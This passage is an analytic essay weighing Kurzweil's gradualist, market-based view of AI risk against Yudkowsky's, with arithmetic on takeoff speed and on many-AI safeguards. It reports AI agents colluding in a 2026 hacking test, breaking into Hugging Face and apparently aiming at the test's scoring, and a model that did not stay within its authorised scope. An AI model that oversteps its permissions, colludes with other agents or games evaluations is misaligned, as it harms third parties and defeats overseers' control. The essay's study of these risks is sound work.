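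Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the idea that a society would slide towards disaster without a fight. He accepts that Kulveit and colleagues describe how one change reinforces another, but says they leave out the feedback that counteracts change. People notice what is happening to them, argue about it, organise and resist, and they may do so before the technology arrives because they expect it. If enough depositors believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of AI could likewise cause political upheaval whether or not the fear is justified. Jedlička therefore expects reversals and sudden breaks, and thinks a smooth decline is unlikely.

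This is a good criticism, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because resistance may come too late or be aimed at the wrong thing, and social conflict is itself dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance too and give reasons it might fail, so the dispute is over how strong it would be. The objection also applies to Kurzweil, whose smooth curves leave little room for people who refuse the next step. If Jedlička is right, strikes, elections and protests will affect the values in AI at least as much as what people choose to buy.

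## One decisive design or many chances to correct

Voters, strikers and customers can influence AI only if it arrives slowly enough for them to act. Kurzweil assumed it would, but Yudkowsky thought it might not, so he wanted a design that would be good enough before people lost the power to change it.

### A first design that may not exist

On page 420, Kurzweil discusses Yudkowsky's work in two sentences, including the demand for zero nonrecoverable errors. He then says that no absolute protection exists and recommends the open market. He goes on to describe a world in which strong AI "is emerging from many diverse efforts" and people build it into their infrastructure and eventually their bodies. The demand would be hard to apply in that world, but he doesn't call it mistaken or deny the danger behind it.

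In that world, nobody would have an initial design to get right, any more than the first Londoners had one for London. Kurzweil had some reason to think of AI this way in 2005. Chapter 5 describes thousands of AI programs already in use in industry. It covers methods based on hand-written rules, probability, neural networks and the imitation of evolution. He had used several of these himself, and he expected brain research to add more.

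This gives him a reason to doubt that Yudkowsky's problem will arise, but it doesn't solve the problem if it does. To refute the demand, Kurzweil would have to show that no single AI could gain a decisive advantage, or that people could still correct one that did. He partly concedes that they couldn't. He begins the sentence about Yudkowsky with "Given that self-improving strong AI cannot be recalled", which he states as a fact and doesn't attribute to anyone. Companies usually recall products that turn out to be dangerous, so Kurzweil is recommending the market where, by his own account, one of its usual corrections is unavailable.

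Kurzweil could answer that only the self-improving version can't be recalled, and that the market will already have shaped the versions before it. That is a good answer if there are many earlier versions and they arrive far enough apart for people to learn from each one.

AI has since developed in many steps, as Kurzweil expected, but from fewer sources. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and each company runs many copies of the same one. One round of training can therefore determine how a system behaves for millions of people. This is much closer to a single design than Kurzweil suggested, although later designs will follow.

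### How long runaway AI would take

Kurzweil's main argument that people will have time is his passage on runaway AI. He accepts the logic of self-improvement and calls his view "only slightly different" from the usual one. He differs in expecting a delay, which he illustrates with the hundred people from a shopping mall. He expects rapid acceleration only when machines are equivalent to a great many engineers.

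An essay that Yudkowsky first wrote in 1996 leaves this delay out. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that machines take over the research when they reach human level. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

However many doublings there are, the total never exceeds four years. The speed would not really become infinite at the end, because chips have physical limits and researchers have to wait for factories and experiments. Goertzel (2015) writes in *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book of that name, that Yudkowsky now rejects parts of the essay. But the sum shows how much depends on when machines begin doing the research. Kurzweil allows sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity. Goertzel,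 who shares much of Kurzweil's optimism, expected the gap to be "significantly less than 16 years".

Kurzweil's own hardware figures are also evidence against a long delay. He expected the world's computers to have the capacity of ten billion brains by around 2030, only a year after the first machine passes the Turing test. If one program could then do the work of a good engineer, a ten-thousandth of the world's computers could run a million copies of it, and getting them running might take little longer than copying a file.

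That leaves the time a machine needs to learn engineering, which Kurzweil does rely on. He says computers will need time to master the necessary skills and combine them with the necessary knowledge. His shopping mall example suggests that they will reach ordinary human ability first and learn engineering later, but language models have developed in a different order. The Claude agents that did safety research in 2026 could read papers, write code and run experiments, but they couldn't have done ordinary physical tasks such as pushing a trolley round a supermarket.

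However, those agents didn't set off runaway improvement. People chose the problems and supplied the tests, and every attempt still took computing time. Engineering skill was evidently not enough by itself, which gives some support to Kurzweil's idea of a period of consolidation, though we can't tell from this whether that period will last two years or sixteen.

### Learning from mistakes

Kurzweil says in chapter 8 that people "cannot rely on trial-and-error approaches" to existential risks, and he counts unfriendly AI as one of these. But a market works by trial and error, so he appears to recommend a method for AI that he has ruled out.

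The two statements are compatible if people make their mistakes early. A test pilot learns how a new aircraft stalls at ten thousand feet, where there is room to recover, so that nobody has to learn it near the ground. Kurzweil could say that weak AIs serve the same purpose, because people can find faults while they do little harm and repair them before a machine is powerful enough to threaten everyone.

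For this to work, the faults that matter must already be visible in weak machines, and the repairs must last as the machines get stronger. If a machine behaves well only because it still needs people, the first condition would fail without anybody noticing. Kurzweil gives no reason to expect either condition to hold, but his argument doesn't rule out either one.

A good safety record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a system gets through *n* independent trials without a disaster, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of disaster in each trial is below about 3/*n*, because (1 − 3/*n*)^*n* is about 0.05. After a thousand clean trials, the chance could still be 0.3 per cent per trial, which would make a disaster in the next thousand about 95 per cent likely. Even this limit applies to the next thousand trials only if they resemble the last thousand,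 and Kurzweil expects each machine to be cleverer than the one before.

Yudkowsky also wanted a chance to correct mistakes. In 2001, *Creating Friendly AI* proposed a "controlled ascent", in which the programmers ask the AI to hold off on rapid self-improvement while they catch up. The pause works only if the AI agrees to it, so the programmers would already need to have made the AI cooperative.

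Goertzel and Joel Pitt made a similar proposal in 2012. They wanted the early stages of self-improvement to go slowly, with people closely involved, and suggested giving the AI a strong desire to consult others before it changed itself, accepting that this would slow its improvement. Kurzweil expected progress to be gradual anyway, but Goertzel and Pitt thought engineers might have to make it gradual. If they are right, Kurzweil's alternative to a technical strategy will have time to work only if engineers use technical means to slow the AI's self-improvement.

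### Ten AIs instead of one

Even if one AI can't be corrected, other AIs might keep it in check. Some arithmetic shows when this would help. Suppose ten projects of roughly equal power each build an AI, and each AI independently has a 10 per cent chance of being hostile. The chance that all ten are safe is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. But suppose that six safe AIs can restrain the other four. People are then protected as long as no more than four are hostile, and the chance of that is

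Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(10−*k*), for *k* from 0 to 4,

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* AIs are hostile. The sum is about 99.8 per cent, so the arrangement fails only about once in six hundred times.

A single project with the same risk would turn out well 90 per cent of the time. Ten AIs are therefore much better than one if a safe majority can police the rest, and much worse if one hostile AI can do irreparable damage. In the second case, each of the ten projects would have to cut its risk to about 1 per cent to match the single project. Kurzweil's majoritarian strategy and Yudkowsky's local one can each look sensible to its proposer because the two men disagree about what a single hostile AI could do.

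The 99.8 per cent also depends on the AIs failing independently, and real projects have a lot in common. Companies train their models on much the same text, use similar methods and hire each other's staff. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten AIs share a flaw that makes every one of them hostile, and that the rest of each AI's risk is still independent. The overall risk for each AI can stay at 10 per cent while the results for the group change a great deal:

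| Source of each AI's 10% risk | All ten safe | At least six safe |
|---|---|---|
| Separate flaws only | 35% | 99.8% |
| A 5% chance of a shared flaw, plus separate flaws | 55% | 95% |
| A shared flaw only | 90% | 90% |

In the middle row, the chance that the majority fails rises about thirtyfold, from 0.16 to 5 per cent. In the bottom row, ten AIs offer no more protection than one. But the chance that all ten are safe improves, because the failures now happen together. So anyone who relies on a majority should want the designs to be as different as possible, while anyone who thinks one hostile AI would be fatal might prefer ten copies of the best design.

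An incident in July 2026 illustrates the danger of shared flaws. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. *Brief independent investigation*, by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR (2026), found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. If each agent had an independent 10 per cent chance of joining, about 120 would be expected to join. This is an extreme case, because the agents came from one developer and were sending each other messages. Their actions also seemed directed more at how the test was scored than at doing harm. Even so, a safeguard that relied on the majority to restrain the rest would have failed.

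### Open and closed development

Kurzweil hoped that openness would produce a variety of AIs and help people find their faults. Goertzel and Pitt argue in more detail for open-source AI, whose program anyone can read, use and change. They distrust small groups that claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints", and point out that programmers find more bugs when more people can look for them. Secrecy also gives limited protection, because somebody could seize a closed project by force or a disappointed member could take its secrets elsewhere.

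One objection is that terrorists could copy an open AI and turn it into a weapon. Goertzel and Pitt reply that terrorists make little use of the dangerous knowledge already public, apparently because people who join such groups can seldom turn advanced research into working machines. They admit nobody can measure how much protection this gives. That protection also seems likely to weaken as AI improves, because a capable AI could supply the engineering skill terrorists lack.

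Goertzel and Pitt don't claim to have proved their case, and they say neither approach is a panacea. They agree with Kurzweil that nobody can guarantee a friendly AI, but they conclude that people should try to improve the odds. Most of their nine suggestions for doing so are at least partly technical. Trying to improve the odds is a more sensible response to uncertainty than Kurzweil's claim that no purely technical strategy is workable.

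One of their suggestions is a community of AIs with similar ethics, which could correct any member that went astray. They concede that this would not protect against a member that suddenly became far more intelligent than the others, although that member might have trouble seizing the resources it needed. They also expect the community to work better if its members can easily read each other's thoughts, which is easier if they store knowledge in similar ways. But similar AIs are more likely to share flaws, and it isn't obvious how to make them similar enough to understand each other without also making them likely to fail together.

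Bostrom was more doubtful about openness when he analysed it in 2017, mostly because the leaders of a race will be close together if every laboratory has the same algorithms. If the final safety work takes six months after an AI is otherwise ready, a laboratory with a year's lead has time to do it, but one with a week's lead will be overtaken, perhaps by one that skips the work. A laboratory with a narrow lead will also be overtaken if the safe version of its AI runs much more slowly than the unsafe one. Kurzweil wanted people to have many chances to correct their mistakes, but openness could make the race so close that the builders have no time to use them.

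Bostrom also doubted that people would be safe just because there were many AIs. Other human species died out even though the many modern humans living alongside them competed with each other. Open development may make AIs more alike, because laboratories can reuse the same code, including its mistakes.

However, Bostrom distinguished between several kinds of openness. He thought sharing safety methods was almost entirely good. Outsiders can help check safety, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether an AI is safe than about whether it works. Publishing the underlying science might be harmless now but dangerous just before somebody builds a superintelligence. A laboratory could start open and close later, but its early openness would then not guarantee that it would share the benefits. Kurzweil made an exception to openness for the genomes of pathogens, and Bostrom's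 distinctions would have helped him decide what exceptions to make for AI.

Openness and regulation can work together, because an inspector can learn more from a design that outside experts are also free to examine. Goertzel's list of writings in favour of open AI includes a 2008 paper by Hibbard, who had wanted government inspectors in the design teams. It also includes a magazine article that Hibbard wrote with Goertzel and others to accompany a petition for transparent AI.

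In his 2015 review, Goertzel worried about where the case against openness might lead. He read Bostrom as favouring heavy regulation, perhaps with only a few government-approved researchers, and Yudkowsky as saying more plainly that it might be best for a small elite to develop AI in secret. Kurzweil had warned against secretive government programmes of this sort. Goertzel also complained that people often present arguments about how bad the worst case could be as evidence that it is likely. That complaint is fair, but the severity of the worst case still matters if nobody will get a second chance.

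By September 2026 open-weight models were some way behind the best closed ones. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its index of general ability. According to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026), Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its new model, which would put it ahead of the other leading open ones. This lag helps defenders who have the best closed models, and Kurzweil wanted defence to stay "one or more steps ahead". But it also means that a few companies control the most capable AI, so the wide distribution he was counting on doesn't extend to those systems.

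### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler, whose Foresight Institute had produced the nanotechnology guidelines that Kurzweil liked, questioned whether anyone needs to build a single superhuman mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) starts from the tasks people want AI to perform. A program could translate better than any human without having plans for the world. He imagines a huge collection of such services, including some that develop new ones. Together they could do anything a general superintelligence could do, but no single program would have to be in charge.

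AI would still speed up AI research in this picture, and progress could be very fast. But the improvement would happen across many tools and development teams rather than inside one program that rewrites itself. Drexler argues that people could guide and monitor this work without taking part in every step, so supervision needn't slow it down. If so, people might keep control even if AI improves faster than Kurzweil expected.

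Drexler also wants AI systems to compete with and check each other, and he argues that collusion between them is fragile and easy to disrupt. The debate experiments with a weak judge give this idea some support, since a critic often helped the judge reject wrong answers. The attack on Hugging Face counts against it, because those agents found a way to cooperate even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Collusion may be harder to disrupt than Drexler hoped, at least among agents with similar training.

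Drexler doesn't claim that his model solves the problem of controlling AI, and he warns that powerful services could help someone build a dangerous agent or make seductive, addictive products. He also thought that independent agents would offer little that a collection of services could not, but companies now sell agents that work on their own for hours. A customer with a long job may prefer to hand it all to one agent rather than arrange twenty services herself. The market Kurzweil relies on could therefore lead people away from Drexler's safer arrangement, even if that arrangement would work.

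### The arguments of 2025

Yudkowsky restated his side of the dispute in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only on AIs too weak to kill everyone. The ideas must then work on an AI strong enough to do so, and if they fail, nobody will be left to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test it thoroughly on the ground, but some faults appear only in space, where nobody can reach it.

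This version of the argument doesn't require AI to become superintelligent in weeks or hours. Even if progress were as gradual as Kurzweil expected, there would still be a first AI that people couldn't stop. Engineers would get more practice on earlier, weaker models, but that might not prepare them for this one.

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of superintelligence everywhere. That is a big change for Yudkowsky, who used to think plans requiring everyone's agreement were unworkable and preferred to rely on one good team. A halt makes more sense now than it did in 2001, because training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing equipment, which is easier to find than a few programmers working in secret. But it is a surprising outcome for the Friendly AI programme, since it abandons the hope of getting the first design right in the near future.

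The comparison with a space probe may exaggerate how fixed the danger is. Societies can improve their defences as they prepare for strong AI, whereas engineers preparing a launch can't make space easier to survive. An AI that could overwhelm the institutions of 2025 might fail against those of 2040, particularly if those institutions had other AIs to help them. The point at which people can no longer correct a mistake therefore depends partly on how well they have prepared.

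Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, favor this sort of preparation. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They still consider AI important. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Normal Technology* (2025) reports that they compare it to electricity, and quotes their complaint that both utopians and pessimists tend to "treat it akin to a separate species". In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects of AI to unfold over decades, and he sums up catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

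Kurzweil would agree about the separate species. He also relied on gradual change, but his reason was that machines would need time to become good engineers. Electricity became useful slowly because factory owners had to rebuild their factories around it, and AI might likewise spread no faster than people can reorganise their work. Slow adoption is a more plausible source of delay than the shopping mall, because it doesn't depend on the machines being slow to learn. But it applies less well to an AI company, which can use its own new model immediately, or to an AI that acts without waiting for anyone to adopt it.

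Narayanan and Kapoor present their forecast as the median outcome and admit they can't be certain of it. They argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. That is an important objection to a worldwide halt, but a median forecast can't settle whether to halt, because people also have to consider what happens if the forecast is wrong.

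Suppose that a halt would cost 1 unit if AI is normal, and that an AI beyond correction would cost 100. If a halt were certain to prevent this, it would be worthwhile whenever the probability *q* of such an AI satisfied

100*q* > 1 − *q*,

which is true when *q* is above about 1 per cent. But if the halt had only a one-in-ten chance of working, *q* would have to be above about 9 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that people can disagree about a halt even when they agree about how likely AI is to be dangerous, because they disagree about whether governments could enforce it.

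Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that they could. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they call nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands, brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Resilience spreads the defences across society, so no one failure is decisive. This is much like Kurzweil's argument for distribution. But they admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, which is difficult because it requires getting better at ordinary policymaking. If policymakers don't do this, Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to end up taking extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective.

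*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay from 2026, attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's view mainly to people wishing it were true, a wish the writer admits to sharing. That may well be right, but it has no bearing on whether the view is correct. A more important objection is that resilience takes years to build, so their plan, like Kurzweil's, works only if AI leaves people enough time.

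### The record of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. People found a fault in one version and could still decide not to release it, as one would expect from Kurzweil's picture of gradual progress.

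But OpenAI's own engineers found the fault, using tests they had designed for the purpose, and Kurzweil's market played no part. No customer had used the model or complained about it, and the commercial pressure was presumably to release it on time. A company can also take risks with a model it hasn't released. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, happened during a test.

The case also raises doubts about whether repairs last. In OpenAI's earlier tests, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target, although its predecessor often had. The next version apparently had a very similar problem. The tests may have been different, so this doesn't prove that the fault came back. But if a company can solve a problem in one model and face it again in the next, a long series of corrections doesn't necessarily produce a safe design.

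So far, developers have been able to respond to the failures they discovered. That is encouraging, but it does little to decide between Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, because both would expect people to recover from mistakes while the machines are fairly weak. Yudkowsky's claim is about a later mistake, and surviving earlier ones doesn't show that people will survive that one.

There is more evidence on whether companies will stop when they find a problem. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Path to Astra* that it kept its largest planned training run of one kind on hold until 28 August, after pausing some other training for two weeks. In September, after another incident, it said it would pause most work with its most capable models. Bostrom had feared that a close race might make it impossible for the leader to pause, but OpenAI paused despite strong competition. However, the August pauses lasted weeks,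 while the final safety work in Bostrom's example needed six months.

Some of the people building AI no longer expect it to slow down enough by itself. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for AI companies to let in outside evaluators, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should control its pace and promised to let in evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. The Associated Press reported that Donald Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

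Kurzweil had expected progress to be gradual because of how technology develops, whereas Amodei was asking people to make it gradual deliberately. Amodei could commit Anthropic to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The rest of his plan depends on rival companies and governments agreeing to slow down together. When Kurzweil declined to sign the 2023 letter, he doubted that they would.
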